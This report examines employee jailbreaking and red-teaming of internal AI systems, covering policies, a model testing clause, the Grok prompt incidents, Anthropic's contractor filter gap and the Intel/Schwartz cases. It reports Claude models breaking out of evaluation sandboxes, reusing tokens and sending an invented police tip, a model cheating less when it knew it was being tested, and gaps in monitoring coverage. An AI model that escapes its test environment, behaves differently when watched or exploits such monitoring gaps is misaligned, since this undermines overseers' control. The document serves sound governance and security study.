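# Sanctioned and unsanctioned employee probing of internal AI systems

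## What counts as employee probing, and who can sanction it

Employee probing is the deliberate testing of an AI system by people who work for the organisation that builds or uses it. They want to find out how the system fails or what they can make it do. Some do this as their job, such as the people AI developers employ to attack their own models before customers can use them. Others do it out of curiosity or because something the system did worried them. Probing is sanctioned if the person's role, a written policy or a specific approval covers it beforehand. Otherwise it is unsanctioned, even if the motive is good.

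The distinction matters because a test and an offence can look the same. Suppose four employees of an AI company each type the same prompt into the same unreleased model. The prompt presents a request for password-stealing software as a scene in a novel, and the model writes the code when it should refuse. The first employee, the tester, tries such prompts as part of the job. The second, the reporting engineer, wondered whether the trick would work and reports that it does. Her colleague, the silent engineer, was just as curious but tells nobody. The fourth, the thief, wants to steal passwords.

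### Jailbreaks, red teaming and insider misuse

All four used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while others, which developers call universal, work on nearly any harmful question in a field. *Risk Report* (February 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes paying outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and also rewarding narrower ones. None of the four employees can tell from one success which kind they have found, which is one reason their employer would want to hear about it.

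Only the tester is red teaming, which means organised testing in which people act as adversaries to find a system's weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. Red teaming differs from tinkering because it is organised. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company picks testers to suit the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will reach, gives them instructions and tells them how to write up their findings. A typical record holds the prompt, the model's output, the type of problem and a risk rating, with notes on how the tester arrived at it. The paper concerns outside testers, but an internal team faces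 the same decisions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming has drifted towards collecting clever "gotcha" results, when its purpose was to ask what a team did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. On that view, the reporting engineer has supplied material for red teaming, but somebody else still has to do the rest of the work.

Insider misuse is the use of legitimate access to cause harm, take data or gain personally. The thief fits this definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) gives more ambitious examples, such as a "rogue employee" who tampers with the training of the next model so that it stays loyal to him. Security departments often use a wider term, insider threat. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies the term to anyone who may use authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA has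 since added material on AI to its guidance, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists negligence and unintentional acts alongside malice. A security team that follows this definition has reason to look into all four employees, but that doesn't mean all four did something wrong.

### Why internal systems are a special case

An internal AI system is any model or AI tool that employees can reach through their work, including a hospital's purchased chatbot and a developer's secret prototype. Writers on AI regulation mostly use a narrower definition. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Meta, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), likewise counts only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should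 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that the public can also use but that do sensitive work inside the developer, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. Their objection also applies to probing, because an employee and a customer may use a model of the same name but get very different versions, with very different connections to other systems.

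Employees often get a model before anyone else, and sometimes they are the only people who get it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, as Stix and colleagues note. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model that it had no plans to release and that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a purely internal system generates none of the user complaints, press coverage and academic study that a public product does. If the novel-scene trick works on such a model, an employee or one of the few outside evaluators the company lets in will have to discover it.

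Staff may also have access to versions with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic tests a production model, it trains a variant that refuses less often, known in the industry as a "helpful-only" model. Its evaluators use the variant to measure the worst that someone could extract from a stolen or jailbroken copy. Anthropic found almost no open refusals in the Claude Opus 4.6 variant, and they stayed rare even under instructions to refuse. Someone misusing this variant could make a plain request instead of using a jailbreak, so a security team that searches its logs for jailbreaks would miss them.

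The risk of probing also depends on what the system can access. Kwon and Casper list read access to the company's code, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. Some staff can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a model. Unlike a jailbroken public chatbot, which produces text, a jailbroken agent with this access can take actions, so an employee's test question may lead to damage.

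Damage can also happen without a test. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch further agents without permission checks or monitoring, and other jobs on the cluster were deleted, apparently by accident. This was neither probing nor misuse of access, because the employee was not running a test and had no harmful purpose.

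### Who can sanction a test

The clearest source of permission is a job role. An employee hired to attack models does not need approval for each prompt, but her permission is limited to her current assignment. If that assignment is to test the release version with its safeguards on, a private session with the helpful-only variant is not covered.

A standing policy can authorize employees who are not testers to probe internal models. An employer might let any employee try to jailbreak them, provided they use a test account and report any successful jailbreak within a day. If both engineers used such an account and did the same probing, the policy would cover the one who reported it, while the one who kept quiet would have broken its terms.

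Specific approval names a person, a system and usually a period. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein, of the independent evaluator METR, who spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An engineer inside a company could ask for similar approval on a smaller scale, such as permission to test one model with a given set of prompts for an afternoon. The approval has to come from someone with authority over the system, which an engineer's manager may not have if another team runs the model. American criminal law has a similar standard. The model jury instructions of the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western United States, refer to the computer's owner or whoever "controls the right of access".

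If none of these covers the reporting engineer, she can only hope the company accepts her probing afterwards, for example when her manager reads the report, thanks her and moves on. This is the weakest of the four, and strictly speaking it leaves her probing unsanctioned, because the company never allowed it and has only decided not to punish her. She could not rely on that decision when she typed the prompt, and because nobody had set limits, her manager has no standard for judging her conduct. The decision is also likely to depend on what she found. Her manager will thank her for a useful finding, but if it is embarrassing, someone may ask why she was looking.

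Organisations can also abuse after-the-fact authorisation. In 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's cloud storage. According to the court's account on FindLaw, Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, and other staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) the Ninth Circuit held that the hackers' crime "could not be laundered through Uber's post hoc authorization". The court's jury instructions now quote the case's rule that authorisation "is assessed at the moment of access". Although the hackers were outsiders who had stolen data, the point about timing also applies to employees. An employer is free to forgive its own engineer, but that does not mean the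 engineer had permission at the time.

### Permission to test, to use and to tell

Permission to run a test, permission to use particular files and tools, and permission to discuss the results are separate. Anthropic's bug bounty for outsiders handles each one separately. The company approves each participant and gives them access to a monitored model, which they may use only to seek answers to eight set questions about biology. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits what they may tell others. A participant who seeks an answer to a question of her own breaks the terms, even though she has permission to attack the model.

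These distinctions are harder to see inside a company because staff already have so much access. Suppose the tester is allowed to jailbreak the model and wants to know whether the novel-scene trick can make it leak customer records. Her job may well let her open the customer database, but she still needs someone's agreement before she uses real records in the test, and invented ones would usually be enough. Similarly, permission to ask an agent to write a password stealer does not by itself cover letting the agent run it on a company server.

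The third permission starts to matter for the reporting engineer as soon as she has something to report. Her company's safety team is an obvious place to take it. Whether she may also tell colleagues at lunch, an outside evaluator, the press or a regulator is a separate question in each case, and for a regulator the law may decide instead of the employer. She may be allowed to disclose that a flaw exists but not the exact prompt that exploits it. In a large company, each of the three permissions is likely to come from someone different, and approval from one does not bind the others: the team that runs the model, the owner of the data, and whoever decides what is confidential.

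### What tells the four employees apart

If the model gives the same reply each time, the company's log will hold four identical transcripts, each containing the prompt and working code. Nothing in them shows a purpose, so an investigator has to look at the context around them.

| Evidence | Tester | Reporting engineer | Silent engineer | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission dated before the test | Role or test plan | None, unless a policy applies | None, unless a policy applies | None, though he may claim some |
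| Account | Test account | Everyday work account | Everyday work account | Everyday account, or one he believes nobody logs |
| Other prompts that day | Work through a plan | Stop once the trick works | Stop once the trick works | Go on to fix and improve the code |
| What happens to the code | Goes into the test record | Goes into the report | Stays in the session | Leaves the company, or runs |
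| Report | In the agreed format | Soon after, unprompted | None | None, or only after questions begin |

Approval given before the test is better evidence than an explanation given afterward, because it is much harder to fake. A report also takes time to write, so an hour after the test a security team can't tell an engineer who will report it from one who won't, and a team that moves fast will treat them alike. Silence is hard to interpret, since an engineer may say nothing out of embarrassment, forgetfulness or fear of punishment, or because he is a thief who has not acted yet. A report doesn't rule out theft either, because a thief can file one after copying the code.

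The evidence may also be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic concedes that its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees. The company also aims to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported wider monitoring of internal agents and work on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Better logs would help with most rows of the table, but a search for harmful output would still flag all four employees,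 and somebody would have to ask about the approvals.

An employer's rules also change how these people behave. Under a strict ban, the engineer admits to breaking the rules when she reports what she found, so she has good reason to keep quiet the next time. The company loses the information, and the thief, who meant to break the rules anyway, carries on. A loose rule that excuses anything done as a test lets both engineers speak freely, but it also gives the thief a ready excuse when someone asks what he was doing. The documented cases, which range from written policies to dismissals and a prosecution, provide evidence of how far an employer can avoid this trade-off. Conditions such as a separate test account and a short deadline for reporting look promising in theory, because an honest engineer can meet them in a few minutes and they make it much harder for the thief to claim he was testing.

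## What acceptable-use policies say about testing

An acceptable-use policy is an organisation's written rules on what its staff may do with its systems. It is the obvious place to set conditions for testing, such as using a test account or reporting findings by a deadline, but few published policies include any. Organisations wrote them mostly to prevent data leaks and careless use, so an employee who wants to know whether she may try to break the office chatbot has to infer the answer from rules on those subjects.

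### Government rules of behaviour

US federal agencies take their security rules from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rewrote in 2020. Its PL-4 entry requires an agency to write rules of behaviour for everyone who uses a system. Before getting access, each user must confirm in writing that they "have read, understand, and agree to abide by" the rules. PL-4 leaves the content of the rules to the agency and does not mention testing. According to Cloudaware's *PL-4 Rules of Behavior*, FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, requires agencies to review the rules at least every three years and users to acknowledge them again at least once a year. Rules reviewed in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, could therefore have stood unchanged until 2026.

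The agencies' own rules are stricter. In 2013, for example, the US Department of Health and Human Services barred its staff from circumventing security safeguards or reconfiguring systems except as authorised. An employee reading that today would probably conclude she needs permission to try a jailbreak, but she would not learn whom to ask or whether a chatbot's refusals count as a security safeguard.

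Under CA-8 in the same catalogue, agencies run penetration tests, in which testers look for weaknesses in a system by trying to break in. An optional addition covers red-team exercises. NIST expects PL-4 on every federal system but CA-8 only on those where a failure would do the most damage, so many systems have rules for users but no required penetration testing.

NIST has a separate manual for the tests themselves, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). It is built around rules of engagement, the written scope, methods, limits and contacts that everyone agrees on before a test. These rules give the test team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". NIST's template has fields for the testers' names, the schedule, the target systems, the permitted techniques,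 the handling of data, the grounds for halting and the signatures. The authority covers only the named testers, so it does not protect a colleague who uses the same tools on the same machine.

The template predates chatbots. It calls for network addresses because most of the danger in a conventional test depends on which machines the testers touch. A language model can also do harm through what it writes, so an AI tester has to add a list of topics.

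### Workplace policies on generative AI

Employers' policies on generative AI mostly leave out testing. The UK Cabinet Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) encouraged officials to be curious about the new tools but forbade them to enter classified or sensitive information. The City of Boston's *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) likewise favoured responsible experimentation, and asked staff to check the output, disclose their use of AI and keep private information out of prompts. Neither document addresses deliberate attempts to defeat a tool's safeguards. Staff could reasonably read them as permission to find out what a chatbot gets wrong, but it is unclear whether that permission extends to jailbreaking.

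An engineer who tests her company's internal AI system may also have signed an older IT policy that could prohibit it. The SANS Institute, a security training company, offers employers a template that prohibits circumventing the security of any "host, network or account" and bars security scans unless the employee notifies the company first. It is unclear whether a model's refusal to write malware counts as part of a host's security, so an employer can argue either way, depending on whether it wants to punish the engineer or keep her. Because the company can decide after seeing the result, an engineer who reports one is in about the same position as if there were no policy.

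### What AI developers require of customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published usage policies that allow testing with the company's approval. Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI's usage policies of January 2024 made an exception for work "supported by OpenAI", such as red teaming. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 bans circumventing safety filters but allows Google to make exceptions, for instance on educational or scientific grounds. This provision is general, and the policy doesn't explain how a tester can get an exception.

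An employee whose employer buys its AI needs permission from both the employer and the developer to test it. A hospital's head of IT can approve a test of the hospital's chatbot, but the developer can still treat the test as a breach and suspend the hospital's account. The employee has probably never seen the contract between the hospital and the developer.

Staff at the developer are in an odder position, because their employer wrote these policies for customers. In an account of its protections for dangerous subjects, Anthropic notes that it gives some users access to models whose output its real-time classifiers do not restrict. These classifiers are separate, smaller models that check traffic and block what they recognise as dangerous. But an engineer at the company could not tell from the public policy whether her job counts as authorisation, so she would have to look for an internal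 document.

### The parts of a testing clause

An employer could cover most of this in a half-page policy. It first has to decide who may test, and the answer can differ between groups of employees. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PL-4 Rules of Behavior* describes separate rules for general users and for privileged users, who have special powers over a system. With AI, privileged users would include anyone who can edit a system prompt or turn off a filter. They can do more damage by mistake and hide their actions more easily, so they need tighter rules than people who can only type into a chat window.

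The clause also needs to list the systems employees may test. An ordinary employee can't check whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet, and specialists get this wrong too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, because an outside evaluator's environment had internet access it should not have had. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. If the list includes only systems whose owners have done this check, employees don't have to guess whether a system is isolated.

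The testing clause should ask testers to use invented data. When they test agents, access credentials matter as much as records. Anthropic tells evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment so that the model being tested can't reach them. An employer can require further approval for tests involving weapons or working malware. It should ban sexual images of children altogether, since creating them is a crime in many countries whatever the purpose.

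A policy can easily leave out when a tester should stop, and a tester who has just succeeded naturally wants to see how much further she can go. Anthropic's guidance includes a similar rule for models. Before the real evaluation starts, evaluators should task a model with escaping its enclosure and instruct it to stop and report if it gets out. They should also set boundaries by instructing the model not to use the internet, for example, rather than telling it that there is no internet. In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

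Labelling a test in the prompt can change the result. thezvi quotes an experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on a version of Claude trained to cheat at its tasks. On one set of impossible coding problems, the model cheated significantly less when researchers framed the problems as a test for cheating. Labelling the account instead lets the security team identify the test without revealing it to the model.

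Finally the employee needs one address for reports and a deadline. Other routes, such as a regulator, belong in a policy on raising concerns.

### A model clause

A sample acceptable-use policy lets any employee test the AI systems on an approved list to find out how they fail, using a test account and invented data. Employees need written approval from the system's owner to test any other system, a version with reduced safeguards, or a system that can act outside the test environment. They need written approval from the safety team to ask for anything to do with weapons or malware, and they may never try to produce sexual material involving children. They may not change a system's prompt, settings or safeguards, run harmful output, or copy it anywhere except into their report. If a safeguard fails, real personal data appears, or the system does something outside the test, they must stop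 and report it to the safety team within one working day. Employees who come across a failure in ordinary work must report it and not try to repeat it. The employer will not discipline anyone for a test that follows these rules or for an honest mistake reported promptly, but the rules do not protect anyone who takes data, does harm on purpose or hides a failure.

Suppose the reporting engineer works under this clause and wants to know whether framing a request as a scene in a novel will get the model to misbehave. She needs the safety team's approval to ask for a password stealer, but she can instead give the model a harmless rule, such as keeping an invented code word secret, and see whether the scene makes it break the rule. If it does, she stops and reports, and the safety team can decide whether to try the dangerous version. If she misread the clause and asked for the password stealer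 anyway, a prompt report would still protect her. The silent engineer loses that protection by not reporting within one working day. The thief gains little from the clause, because using a test account draws attention to his session, and he can't claim he was following the rules once he takes the code away.

In the second situation, a hospital clerk asks the purchased chatbot to summarise a patient's appointments, and the summary includes another patient's diagnosis. She is tempted to enter a few more names to see if it happens again. Under the clause, she reports the first leak and stops, since each further attempt could expose another real record. The hospital's IT staff can then get the developer's agreement and repeat the request with invented patients. The clerk never set out to test anything, so a clause that protected only planned tests would give her no reason to come forward.

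### The changes to Grok's prompt

Even a good clause works only if people follow it. Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, attributed strange behaviour by its chatbot Grok to an unapproved change in the system prompt. In February, users discovered that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking, thinking it would help, and the company reversed it.

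In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had altered the prompt of the version that answers posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, the change broke its internal policies and bypassed the code review required for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

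Even if one of these changes began as an experiment, it differed from probing, which leaves the chatbot the same for the next user. Changing the live prompt altered what Grok told members of the public, who did not know about the change, and the effect lasted until somebody noticed. An employee who is curious about a new instruction can try it on a private copy. For these reasons, the model clause forbids changes to prompts and settings even during an otherwise permitted test, and a good motive, which the employee in February apparently had, is not much of a defence.

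By May, xAI had both a policy and a review process, and one person bypassed both. Publishing the prompt is the most interesting of xAI's remedies because it lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction without relying on xAI's staff. This works only if the published prompt is the one in use.

### Eleven months without a filter

At Anthropic, the failure was in the technical controls. An internal-use flag that switched off filters for outside contractors disabled the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The contractors' job was to converse with the company's models and rate them. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, they had around 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 2,700 per person. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had screening too weak to keep out the kind of person the classifiers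 are meant to stop.

Nobody was alerted, because the flag also suppressed the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Most of these contractors were simply doing their assigned work, on a system with fewer safeguards than its owner believed. Even a well-drafted rule about their conduct would not have revealed the missing safeguards.

Anthropic later had another Claude model search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

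That is fairly reassuring, with two reservations. First, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have suited their aims. Yet red teamers' transcripts are the ones that staff only sampled, reading about one in twelve. Second, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic justifies keeping customers' data for 30 days on the grounds that the steps of a weapons project can each look harmless and become alarming only when someone puts them together. If so, short conversations are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, unless the reviewers also looked at what each person asked over several months.

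Anthropic also revised its February 2026 assessment of the risk from its models at the time, raising it from very low to low. The February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

A smaller incident on the same platforms is closer to ordinary misconduct. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

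### Technical limits on staff access

After these incidents, Anthropic is moving towards relying less on written rules and more on software that prevents breaches. It plans to add controls that stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says the standard protections in its own high-risk evaluations now include a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Such controls would help an employee who starts an agent from an old script without realising that it skips the safety checks. Something similar led to the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, and ai.rud.is reports that the company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks.

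Anthropic's security standard requires two people to approve access to a model's weights, the files that make up the model. But the company excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard is meant to withstand, so someone who knows the systems well may still be able to get round the controls deliberately.

Monitoring has gaps as well. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gave these rates for one of the two automated monitors that check internal use after the fact:

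| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Potentially consequential actions by agents in common coding tools | 25% |
| Other programmatic use with signs that the model is using tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Software then filters the results down to about 50 cases a week for people to read. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring, but at the earlier rates the company would almost certainly have learned of an employee's jailbreak in an ordinary chat only if she reported it.

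Hard limits also get in the way of legitimate testers. In August Anthropic still allowed evaluations that needed internet access. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October the company had cut off the web in all its internal tests, after Claude had exploited server flaws, reused access tokens and sent an invented police tip. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. The cut removes a danger, but it also makes it harder to find out what an agent would do on the open web, where customers will use it.

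Some employees will therefore always need exemptions, and the contractor gap suggests how to grant them. Anthropic's exemption applied to a type of traffic, so it unintentionally covered 50,000 people. If each exemption instead applies to a named person and expires on a set date, a mistake exposes far fewer people for less time. Logging should stay on when a filter is turned off, so that the company can later see who used the exemption and for what.

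## Intel and Randal Schwartz: an unapproved password test that became a crime

In 1993 Randal Schwartz, a contractor at Intel, tested the company's passwords without asking anyone, to show that security had slipped. An Oregon jury later convicted him of three computer crimes. The case did not involve AI, but Schwartz was in much the same position as the reporting engineer would be if she delayed her report. He had found a real weakness without approval and had told nobody by the time the company noticed.

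### From a missed password to a police search

The fullest account of the case is *State of Oregon v. Randal Lee Schwartz* (Deits, 2001), the Oregon Court of Appeals' decision. Because a jury had found Schwartz guilty, the court read the evidence in the prosecution's favour.

Schwartz began working for Intel as an independent contractor in the late 1980s. He wrote programs, installed and maintained systems, and helped users. Around the start of 1992 he moved to the Supercomputer Systems Division, whose machines could cost millions of dollars and were used in areas such as nuclear weapons safety. That spring he fell out with an Intel systems administrator over an e-mail problem and ended his contract with the division. Intel disabled his passwords on the division's computers but missed one, called Brillig. Schwartz went on working for another part of Intel.

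In March 1993 a network administrator named Brandewie found Schwartz running a "gate" program, which let people outside Intel connect to a computer inside it. Schwartz used it to read his e-mail when he was travelling. He acknowledged that he knew outside access broke company policy, and he agreed to alter the program. In July Brandewie found a similar program. Schwartz protested that he had made it secure, and Brandewie replied that it broke the policy anyway. Schwartz then asked Intel to close his account on that computer and moved the program to another. When the second computer proved too slow, he moved the program to one called Brillig.

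In the autumn Schwartz downloaded Crack, a program that guesses passwords by encrypting likely candidates and comparing the results with a system's stored list of encrypted passwords. It gave him the password of a user called "Ron B." on Brillig. Schwartz logged in as that user, knowing he had no authority to do so, and copied the division's password file to another Intel computer, where Crack found the passwords of more than 35 people, including the division's general manager.

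Schwartz apparently believed that proving security had worsened since he left would win back the respect he had lost. But he also realised that he had, in his words, "stepped out of my bounds". He told nobody in the division, stored the results and went to California to teach a class. When he came back, he ran Crack on the same file again, on a faster computer, to get "the most interesting figures" for a report.

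On 28 October an administrator, Mark Morrissey, noticed Crack running. While investigating, he also found the gate program on Brillig. The next day he and others at Intel decided to call the police, who searched Schwartz's home on 1 November and interviewed him there. The search found nothing incriminating, but prosecutors later used what Schwartz told the officers.

### Conviction, appeal and a clean slate

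The first of the three charges was for altering Intel's computers without authorisation by installing the gate programs. The other two concerned the password test and were for using a computer for the purpose of theft, once for the password file and once for the individual passwords. Prosecutors did not separately charge him with unauthorised access for logging in as Ron B., although that seems the plainest description of what he did. In the *2011 Oregon Revised Statutes*, unauthorised access is normally a misdemeanour, while the two offences they charged are felonies.

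The jury convicted Schwartz on all three counts in 1995. According to Neowin's *Intel 'hacker' sentence expunged*, he received five years of probation, 480 hours of community service and 90 days of deferred jail time, and had to pay Intel $68,000. His legal bill had passed $170,000 by the end of that year.

On appeal, Schwartz argued that the words "alter" and "without authorization" were too vague to tell people what the law forbade. The court disagreed because the gate programs had changed the computers by opening them to the outside, and Schwartz knew that company policy prohibited this. It reasoned that anyone who breaks the owner's policy without seeking an exception can be reasonably certain of acting without authorisation.

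Schwartz answered the theft charges by arguing that Intel still had everything it had before, since the file had stayed where it was and the users could still log in. The state replied that a password has value only while nobody else knows it. Deits sided with the state, mainly because the statute lists "proprietary information" among the things a person can steal, and several people can hold the same information at once.

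Schwartz also asked the court to merge the two theft convictions. It refused because the several weeks between the two runs of Crack had given him time to change his mind. The second run, which he meant to improve his report, therefore led to a separate conviction.

Schwartz's appeal succeeded only on restitution. The appeal court sent the restitution order back because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Intel needed the outside lawyers who had charged it $8,779.45. Oregon's Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to the notes to *ORS 164.377*, the computer crime statute. In early February 2007, an Oregon court set aside his arrest and conviction, which legally gave him a clean slate, as *Intel 'hacker' sentence expunged* (Espiner, 2007) explained. The 2001 appeal decision remained a precedent, and prosecutors continued to cite it.

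### Was he testing Intel or breaking in?

The prosecution could argue that an honest tester has no reason to hide from the owner. Schwartz had left the division whose passwords he was cracking. When Intel objected to his gate program, he moved it to a machine where he should no longer have had an account. He impersonated a user, collected dozens of working passwords and kept them for weeks. His statement to the police, as reported in techpartner.news' *Intel hacker has charges quashed after 12 years*, is more damaging. He said he needed the passwords in case Intel caught him and shut him down: "the more passwords I had, the longer I could continue". A tester can prove that passwords are weak by counting the ones that fail, without keeping any to preserve his access.

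The defence could point out that the court's account doesn't mention Schwartz selling a password, reading anyone's files or taking the list outside Intel. He ran Crack on Intel's own machines, where an administrator could see that it was his. The weakness was real, and he maintained systems for a living. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, his supporters claimed that no document from before the prosecution, not even a handwritten note, showed anyone at Intel objecting to his behaviour. That claim does little to help him on the gate programs, since he admitted knowing the policy, but it helps more on the password charges, because the court describes no earlier warning about testing passwords.

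"Theft" is an odd word for what Schwartz did with the password file, but his silence made the defence much harder. If he had stopped after cracking Ron B.'s password and told the division that afternoon, he would still have run Crack without approval, but the prosecution would have had no copied file, second run or collection of cracked passwords to show the jury.

A testing policy like the model clause would have helped with some of the facts against him:

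| Fact | Effect of a clear testing policy |
|---|---|
| Two warnings about gate programs | None. He knew the rule and broke it for convenience |
| Testing a division he had left | He would have known whose approval he needed, though they might have refused |
| Logging in as Ron B. | Little. No sensible policy lets a tester impersonate a user without approval |
| Copying the file and cracking over 35 passwords | A rule on when to stop would have ended the test at the first password |
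| Several weeks of silence | A deadline would have required a report before he left for California |
| The second run | He would have had to report the first run before starting another |

Password cracking is a standard technique in NIST's testing manual, so with the division's approval, Schwartz could have run the same program on the same file as a routine audit. He would still have faced the first charge, which concerned the gate programs, because those were not a test.

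### Oregon law since the appeal

Oregon's Supreme Court has since narrowed the statute twice. In *State of Oregon v. Caryn Aline Nascimento* (Balmer, 2016), a deli clerk had printed lottery tickets on her store's terminal and taken them without paying. The court upheld her theft conviction but threw out her conviction for using the terminal "without authorization". Her manager had trained her to print tickets on it, and breaking the store's rules did not cancel that permission. The court added that the analysis would differ if an employer used passwords or security codes to block an employee from certain data or functions.

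That is hard to reconcile with the 2001 decision, which treated a breach of company policy as enough. A prosecutor would probably find the first charge against Schwartz harder to prove today, at least for the computer on which he had a valid account. But the clerk's case differs from his because her employer had allowed her to print tickets, while Intel had never allowed Schwartz to open its network.

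The theft charges look more likely to hold up. In *State v. Azar* (DeHoog, 2024), the court ruled four to three that a man who sold supposedly stolen goods on eBay had not committed computer crime. Under the ruling, the theft must either interfere with someone's protected interests in a computer or its contents, or depend on computer technology to reach the thing stolen. Copying a secret password file seems to meet the first condition, and copying an unreleased model's weights might too, even if an engineer did it only to prove that she could. She would be safer reporting that she had access to the weights, without copying them.

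### The federal "gates" test

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It applies to anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. For years federal courts disagreed about whether it covered employees who used permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

The Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. An acquaintance who was working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although his training had covered the ban on personal use. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

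The Supreme Court reversed the judgment upholding that conviction. Barrett (2021), in *Nathan Van Buren v. United States*, described the question as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database. An employee who may take information from Folder Y does not break this law by taking it for a bad reason, but she does break it if she gets into Folder X, which is closed to her, and takes information, even if she could have collected a paper copy.

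Under the statute, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he is "not entitled so to obtain", and much of the argument was over the word "so". The government took it to bring in any explicit limit on the circumstances, including an employer's rules. Barrett took it to mean only "by using a computer he may access". Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that whether someone is entitled to information depends on the circumstances. Barrett replied that, on such a reading, an employee who checks the news on a work computer could be a criminal. Guilt could also depend on how a rule was worded, because one police department might forbid using the database for private purposes while another might forbid using the information from it for those purposes.

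None of these decisions concerned a language model, so applying them to one takes some inference. Suppose the reporting engineer has an account on an internal model and jailbreaks it with her scene from a novel. She has not entered anything that was closed to her. The company may have forbidden jailbreaks, but under the gates test, breaking a rule about use is not enough to violate the CFAA. The same is true of the thief if he uses the same prompt, because his motive doesn't matter. He faces liability under the CFAA once he uses the stolen passwords to get into other people's accounts.

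A prosecutor might argue that the model's safeguards count as a gate on access to the computer. This argument seems weak when the model refuses to write malware, because the refusal limits what the model writes and doesn't close off any part of the computer. The argument is stronger when the model can reach files that the employee cannot. If she gets an agent to fetch personnel records that her own account can't open, she has probably taken information from a part of the computer that is closed to her.

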